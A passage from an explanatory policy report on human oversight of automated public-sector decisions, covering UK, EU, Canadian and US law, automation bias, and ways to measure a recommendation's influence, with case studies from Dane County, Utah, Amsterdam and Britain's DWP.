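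A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Information Commissioner's Office explains what counts as meaningful involvement in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Someone should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limits and have the authority to change the result. They should do this in every case, so spot checks aren't enough. Only entering data for the software to process doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

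By this standard, Australian aged care assessors who fill in a form and must accept the computed level would not be meaningfully involved in the decision. A Kentucky judge who could refuse a recommendation with two words probably would be, even though the recommendation changed many bail decisions. The British test mainly concerns whether the official could decide otherwise and properly considered the case. It can detect rubber-stamping, but an official can pass it and still be strongly influenced by a default.

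The draft guidance may also exclude some fixed-rule tools. Under the guidance, software does not make its own decision if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could argue that an automatic income limit is similar. Software that uses profiling to decide whether someone is entitled to a benefit does count as making a decision, but a program like Spain's BOSCO, which rejected widows for ticking the wrong box, is harder to classify.

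The test is much weaker for the intelligence services. Their decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if the process includes an *opportunity* for a person to accept, reject or influence the result, even if no one uses it. In ordinary cases, ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, subject to Parliament's approval.

The regulator's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions was still to come in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026).

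Decisions in which an official is meaningfully involved are often still subject to review and transparency duties under other areas of law, according to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, a London public-sector innovation body, and the law firm Shoosmiths. For example, British courts can overturn a decision if an official who had discretion applied a rigid policy instead of considering the case. A claimant could use this rule against an official who always follows the software, but would need evidence that the official does so.

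### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is better suited to recommendations because many of its duties apply even when a person makes the final decision. The systems it classes as high-risk include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, and AI that prioritises emergency calls or triages emergency patients.

The Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Suppliers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which is an unusually direct recognition in law that recommendations can affect officials. But awareness may not be enough, since hiring and lending professionals passed on an AI's bias despite a warning.

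A public body that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell people when it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them. Before first using the system, the body must assess the risks to fundamental rights. The assessment covers who might be harmed, how people will oversee the system, and what the body will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

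People can then ask the public body to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it doesn't have to be solely automated. If a nurse places a patient in a low-urgency category after seeing an AI recommendation, the patient might therefore have a right to an explanation under the Act but not under Article 22.

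*Better together? Human oversight as means to achieve fairness in the European AI Act governance* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) argues that the EU AI Act only partly supports fair oversight. It criticises how the Act divides duties between suppliers and users, and the lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last. For example, an agency could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority but assign her 200 files a day, leaving her little time for each.

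Most of these protections don't apply yet. The EU adopted an amendment on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits and emergency triage. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as some medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Triage software that counts as a medical device could fall under the later date.

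The Act's bans, such as those on certain kinds of social scoring, already apply. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have also been postponed. People therefore probably cannot use this right before December 2027. Until then, people in the EU have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law. The Act will also probably not cover software that only follows rules written by people, which excludes several of the tools with the best-documented failures.

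### Canada and the United States

Canada's directive on automated decisions covers federal systems that support an official as well as those that decide alone. Departments must explain refusals and tell people how to challenge them. Software can make the final decision at the two lower impact levels, which cover scores of up to 50 percent on the risk questionnaire. At the two higher levels, which start at 51 percent, an official must make the final decision but could simply accept a pre-filled answer.

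Current US federal policy, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. Agencies must test a tool before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive some of these requirements, and the narrow definition of "high-impact" may leave out tools like Kentucky's.

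Some older rights apply whether or not anyone used software. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer people a hearing before ending their welfare payments. This changes the default, so payments continue until someone has heard the person's side. A right to an explanation after the payments stop would do much less for a person who can't pay the rent in the meantime.

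### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't reliably provide. An agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who checks it. When the tool causes harm, the official gets the blame, even though the agency's managers chose the tool and the official may have had little time to catch its mistake.

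Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the proposal. Under this approach, a benefits agency couldn't promise that staff would catch errors without first testing whether they do.

Human oversight often fails because agencies give reviewers too little power or time. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists conditions for effective oversight in its TechDispatch paper *Human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to judge the result, the authority to change it and the intention to protect the people affected. They also need enough time and must be able to override the system without fear of punishment.

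Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but many could hardly do so in practice because they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to make changes. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

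Child protection staff in Allegheny County could open the original records and often corrected scores that were too low, which shows that oversight can work under better conditions. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it doesn't refute Green's argument, because an agency can comply with many oversight rules without creating those conditions. TechDispatch itself cites Green and warns that relying on human reviewers as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems. The two positions are compatible if agencies must prove that their oversight works and can't use it to excuse a bad tool.

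### One claimant's appeal

Suppose Elena, who lives in an EU country, applies for a disability allowance. Software gives her 58 points, two below the cut-off, and an official accepts its recommendation to refuse. The refusal letter is dated 3 March but arrives on 10 March. It says only that she "does not meet the criteria" and has 30 days from the date of the letter to appeal. Her deadline is 2 April, and she had already lost a week of that time when the letter arrived.

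Elena asks for the reasons. Under the GDPR, an agency normally has up to a month to answer a request for personal data and the logic behind an automated decision, so the reply could arrive after her deadline. Her safest course is to appeal at once and ask to add evidence later, but she may not know that she can. A better letter would have included the reasons, with the 30 days counted from the day she received it.

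The explanation arrives on 24 March and shows that the form records her as able to wash without help. She does need help, and recording that would have added 6 points. She has nine days to get a statement from her occupational therapist, who knows how much help she needs. If it arrives in time, the reviewer corrects the answer and runs the tool again. Her score then rises to 64 and she gets the allowance. Rerunning the same tool works here because the only mistake was in the data.

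Now suppose the answers on the form were correct. Elena can wash without help, but it exhausts her so much that she can't cook or leave the house afterwards, and the form has no question about this. The reviewer reads the therapist's statement, finds that every recorded answer is accurate and runs the tool again. The score is still 58, and the new letter states that a person has reviewed her case. The original default stands because the reviewer checked the calculation, but the problem was that the tool didn't account for her exhaustion.

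European guidelines quoted by the ICO say a reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision. Elena's reviewer would need legal power to award the allowance at 58 points, or at least to send the case to someone with that power.

The reviewer could also assess Elena's file before seeing the score or the first official's decision, because a reviewer who starts from a refusal may look only for a reason to change it. TechDispatch describes a similar way to reduce bias from the first judgement, in which two people judge a case independently. Assessing a file independently takes longer than checking a completed one, so an agency might reserve this for appeals in which the claimant says the tool missed something important.

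### Why individual appeals rarely expose a faulty cut-off

Suppose a benefits agency refuses 10,000 people in a year, 2,000 of them wrongly because its cut-off is too high. If 5 percent of both the rightly and the wrongly refused appeal, the agency gets 500 appeals, 100 of them from people wrongly refused. If 50 reviewers share the appeals equally, each sees ten, of which only two on average involve the faulty cut-off. The reviewer may find that the software applied the agency's rule as intended in those two cases. Even if all 100 people win, another 1,900 remain wrongly refused.

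People who appeal also tend to differ from those who don't. They may be healthier, have help from relatives or understand official letters better, so reviewers may see few of the people whom the tool harms most. An agency can also grant a strong appeal as an exception and leave the rule unchanged. This solves one person's problem but may remove the claimant most likely to challenge the rule in court.

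An ombudsman can examine a whole system. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman could compare the change in the law with how the software cancelled payments, which a claimant who had only a single letter could hardly have done. He could also criticise the aged care department for its weak evidence without having to decide what level of care each person needed. But his recommendations aren't binding, as the aged care department's response showed.

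Collective complaints can also bring similar cases together. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and lets each country decide whether such an organisation can complain without being asked. Because the CJEU reads Article 22 as a prohibition, a regulator doesn't need to wait for a particular claimant to invoke it. Courts can go further than regulators in compensating people. The A$1.2 billion Robodebt settlement, for example, came from a class action, in which many people sue together.

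These routes work only if a regulator or court is willing to act. Privacy International's complaint about the Home Office's immigration tools, for example, has led to no known ruling. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and have threatened legal action. Collective complaints also take money and expertise, so a faulty tool that affects a small or little-known group may never face one.

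Agencies could record what each successful appellant challenged, such as a wrong answer, a missing question or the cut-off itself, to see when several reviewers are correcting the same problem. They could then reopen similar cases, including those of people who never appealed, as American states had to do after wrongly ending children's health insurance.

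## How to measure the influence of a recommendation

To measure a recommendation's influence, an agency has to compare decisions made with the recommendation shown and decisions on similar cases with it hidden. Studying successful appeals may reveal faults in the tool, but not how often it changed a decision. Testing the tool's accuracy on past cases provides no information about the officials who use it. Counting overrides isn't enough either, as Kentucky's bail reform showed.

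### A worked example

Suppose an agency randomly divides 2,000 yes-or-no cases into two groups of 1,000. An AI tool recommends an answer for every case, but officials see the recommendations in only one group. Experts later work out the right answers and find that the tool was right in 900 cases in each group.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Officials matched a right recommendation | 820 of 900 | 850 of 900 |
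| Officials matched a wrong recommendation | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All matches | 850 | 920 |
| Correct decisions | 890 | 880 |

The influence is the difference between the two agreement rates:

influence = 92% − 85% = 7 percentage points

An official's decision is correct if it matches a right recommendation or differs from a wrong one. That gives 820 + 70 = 890 correct decisions with the recommendation hidden and 850 + 30 = 880 with it shown. Seeing the recommendation led officials to decide correctly in 30 more of the 900 cases where the tool was right, but incorrectly in 40 more of the 100 where it was wrong. Officials using the tool therefore did worse than officials alone, who got 890 right, or the tool alone, which got 900 right. A manager who knew only that the tool was 90 percent accurate and that officials agreed with it 92 percent of the time would probably think it was working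 well.

The 7 points are a net figure. If 20 decisions moved away from the recommendation, then 90 must have moved towards it.

With groups of this size, the 95 percent range for the influence is about 4 to 10 points, so the agency can be confident that the recommendation had some effect. The one-point fall in correct decisions could easily be due to chance. The agency would need about 16,000 cases in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall that small. But the rise from 30 to 70 among the wrong recommendations is much too large to be due to chance, which is a good reason to report right and wrong recommendations separately.

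### Ways to make the comparison

Showing officials the recommendation in a random half of cases gives the cleanest comparison, because only chance determines which cases go into which group. The software must still record the recommendations it hides. The main weakness is that the measured influence will be too small if officials have learned to apply the tool's cut-off even when its advice is hidden. The agency could randomly choose officials instead of cases, but it would need many officials, because some are much stricter than others.

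Before launch, an agency can run the tool on live cases without showing officials its recommendations. This can reveal faults before they hurt anyone, and the officials' decisions provide a baseline. The agency can then compare that baseline with decisions made after launch, but a new law, a growing backlog or a different mix of claims could also explain any change.

If every official already uses the tool, researchers can compare cases just above and just below the cut-off where the recommendation changes, as Albright did in Kentucky. They need many cases close to the cut-off, and nothing else that affects decisions can change at that point. The result applies only to borderline cases, and the method fails if officials can alter an answer to move a case across the cut-off.

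A good tool makes few mistakes, so it may take a long time to collect enough wrong recommendations to study. An agency can plant some by giving officials closed cases with recommendations that experts know to be wrong. (Allegheny County's faulty child protection scores were an accidental version of this.) But officials may take more care in an exercise, and invented errors may be easier to spot than the tool's real ones. Planting errors in live cases could harm people unless somebody corrects every one before the decision takes effect.

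None of these designs separates the effect of the advice from the effect of the pre-filled answer. The agency can separate them by showing everyone the same score and randomly varying which answer is pre-filled. If officials refuse 40 percent of claims when "refuse" is pre-filled and 30 percent when "approve" is, the pre-filled answer alone accounts for the difference of 10 percentage points. This test is acceptable only for claims where either answer would be reasonable.

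Logging the time spent on each case is easy. An official who accepts a recommended refusal 15 seconds after opening a 40-page file can't have read it. But the log doesn't show what the official would have decided after reading the file, and staff who know about the log can leave files open while they do something else.

Finally, a second official can decide a random sample of finished cases again, without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. This method works even when there is no comparison group. But two officials often disagree even without a tool, so the agency has to know how often that happens before it can attribute the remaining disagreement to the tool. The method also fails if the tool has influenced the case file itself, for instance because a language model wrote the summary.

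Appeals can't replace a random sample of decisions, because almost all appeals come from people whose claims were refused. Suppose a tool makes officials too generous, and they wrongly approve 50 more claims and wrongly refuse 20 fewer. Appeals would probably fall, and the agency might conclude that its decisions had improved, even though it was making 30 more mistakes.

### Random display in Dane County's bail hearings

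The best-documented trial of this kind took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, which was introducing the Public Safety Assessment at bail hearings. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases only, staff gave the judge a printout with the defendant's scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported early results for 1,891 defendants. In each group, judges released 705 people without cash bail, and the researchers concluded that the printout had little overall effect on decisions.

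*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the same data.

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended release without it | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
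| Decisions that matched the recommendation | 659 of 943 (69.9%) | 716 of 948 (75.5%) |

The influence was 5.6 points, with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 10. An audit that compared only overall release rates would have missed it, because the recommendation made judges more lenient with some defendants and stricter with others, and the two changes cancelled out.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions improved, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. But because the printout was shown at random, the groups with and without it should contain about the same number of people who would commit no new crime if released. In the early data, judges released 494 such people without the printout and 503 with it, so they must have imposed unnecessary bail on about nine fewer people when they had the printout. They also released nine fewer people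 who went on to commit a new crime (202 instead of 211). Together, these are about 18 fewer mistakes in roughly 950 cases, a difference of less than two percentage points that could easily be chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used more elaborate methods and also found no significant improvement.

They also found that following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judges imposed. But in another American city, Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than the algorithm. A county can't safely assume that either result applies to its own judges.

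The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime. Judges released 45 percent of them without cash bail when the printout was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. Lawyers on both sides also had the printout, so some of its influence may have come through their arguments.

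These changes in decisions made no detectable difference to new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. For example, 28 percent of defendants in the printout group committed a new crime, compared with 27 percent of the others. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the tool predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave without bail but not with it. If that is right, even a perfect recommendation about bail could have prevented very little misconduct.

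A larger trial in four Utah counties shows that an agreement rate can mislead. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases that judges decided from written files, without a hearing. Their figures imply that decisions matched the recommendation in about 42 percent of cases when judges couldn't see it and 48 percent when they could. Dane County's judges agreed with the tool far more often, but seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points in both places.

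In Utah, the tool mostly made judges more lenient. The share of all cases in which they set cash bail despite a release recommendation fell from 52.7 to 46.1 percent. Whether this was an improvement depends on how harmful one considers unnecessary bail.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers screen welfare applications and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

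The city first ran the model on nearly a year of applications without letting it affect anyone. Staff reinvestigated the flagged applications to see which flags were mistaken. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

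The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in training, and most of the bias against migrants disappeared on the test data. Between June and August 2023, the city used the new version on all incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The number of investigations rose, while the share that found a problem hardly changed. The city shelved the project that November.

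One likely reason for the extra investigations is that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The cut-off was therefore probably too low for ordinary applicants. It would have been easy to raise, but Lighthouse Reports found no equally simple explanation for the reversed bias.

This was a serious audit of the model, and the city acted on it, but the audit didn't measure the model's influence on staff. The Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, describes a procedure in which one employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigation, another investigates it, and a third makes the final decision. The city wrote instructions and planned training to stop staff trusting the model too much. But there is no sign that it tested these measures by giving staff the same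 kinds of application with and without the flag. The model also completely replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no caseworkers' decisions from the same months to compare it with.

The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists the tool as "out of use" but still includes fairer treatment and better selection among its advantages. Someone who read only the entry wouldn't learn that the pilot achieved neither.

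### Britain's analysis of benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in these requests. An official reviews the requests it rates as high risk and decides whether to pay. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an analysis of requests from April 2024 to March 2025, compares how often the model referred different groups to an official and how often the official then refused to pay.

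| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

The comparison group, set to 1, is people aged 35 to 44 for the age rows and UK nationals for the last row. The model was nearly three times as likely to refer people aged 55 to 65 as the comparison group, but officials refused a much smaller share of their referred requests. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as those of UK nationals. But the model referred a much larger share of non-UK nationals, so the share of all non-UK applicants who were checked and then paid was more than twice as high. This would be a large disparity by the measure Amsterdam chose, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

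DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model, but decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that legitimate applicants whom the model referred typically waited only one day longer for their money. It also calculated that the model was 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, which it describes as combining high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample were high-risk, the figure couldn't exceed 2, so DWP must have weighted the results or meant something else by "equal".

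DWP has taken unusual care to limit the model's influence on officials. It doesn't show them the risk rating or tell them that the model made the referral. It also sends them some low-risk requests, so they can't assume that every request is suspicious. Hiding the rating should work better than a warning about automation bias, because officials can't defer to a rating they never see. The referral itself could still make them suspicious, since many other requests are paid automatically.

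However, the analysis doesn't test how well officials review referrals. DWP counts a referral as correct if the official refused payment, so an official who wrongly refuses an honest claimant makes the model look more accurate. DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard", but to test it, the department would need someone to decide a random sample of these requests again without knowing the first decision.

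### Who should audit, and with what records

An agency has the records and can change what its officials see, but it also has an interest in a good result. The British analysis became public after outside pressure. The campaign group Public Law Project had used freedom of information law to obtain an earlier analysis, which showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). A parliamentary committee then criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). DWP still withholds the model's design and training data from its entry under the British transparency standard, *Universal Credit Advances Model*.

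University researchers can be more independent, though this depends partly on who funds them. The foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop the Public Safety Assessment and also helped fund the research on it in Dane County and Utah. The unflattering results from Dane County suggest that this didn't bias the researchers in the tool's favour. A national audit office or an ombudsman with the power to demand records would avoid this potential conflict of interest.

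For each case, an auditor needs a log of the score, the recommendation, whether the official saw it, and which answer was preselected. The log should also record the tool's version, the cut-off at the time, and the official's first and final answers. It should include recommendations that officials didn't see, because the auditor can't calculate the agreement rate for the hidden group without them.

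Privacy law may prevent an agency from sharing individual files. To work within this limit, journalists from Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and Amsterdam ran them on its own data and sent back the totals. This protected applicants, but the journalists had to trust the city's numbers. The city also couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier results, so an agency should keep the exact data and code behind every test it reports.

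### Is it fair to hide or vary the advice?

Showing a recommendation at random means a person's treatment may depend on the last digit of a case number. This is easiest to defend for a new tool, because officials have always decided without it and nobody knows yet whether it helps. Harvard University's ethics board approved the Dane County trial, which found no harm to either group. An agency shouldn't hide a recommendation just to measure its influence if there is already good evidence that the recommendation prevents serious harm. It could still introduce the tool office by office in random order, as the hospitals in the palliative care trial did.

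Giving officials false advice is harder to justify than giving them none, since it could lead them to harm someone they would otherwise have treated correctly. Closed cases are the right place to test the effects of false advice, because the real decisions have already been made.

The people affected should also have a say. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, and dropped age and some other variables after hearing its concerns. But the council wanted the experiment stopped, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and the live pilot led to more investigations. The council's objection applied much more strongly to that pilot than to the earlier unseen test, which had no consequences for applicants.

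An agency should also decide beforehand what result would make it abandon the tool, and wait for the trial's results before using the tool in all eligible cases. Dane County began giving judges the printout in all eligible cases on 3 January 2020, according to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019). The trial's final report found no benefit, and its summary is dated four years later.
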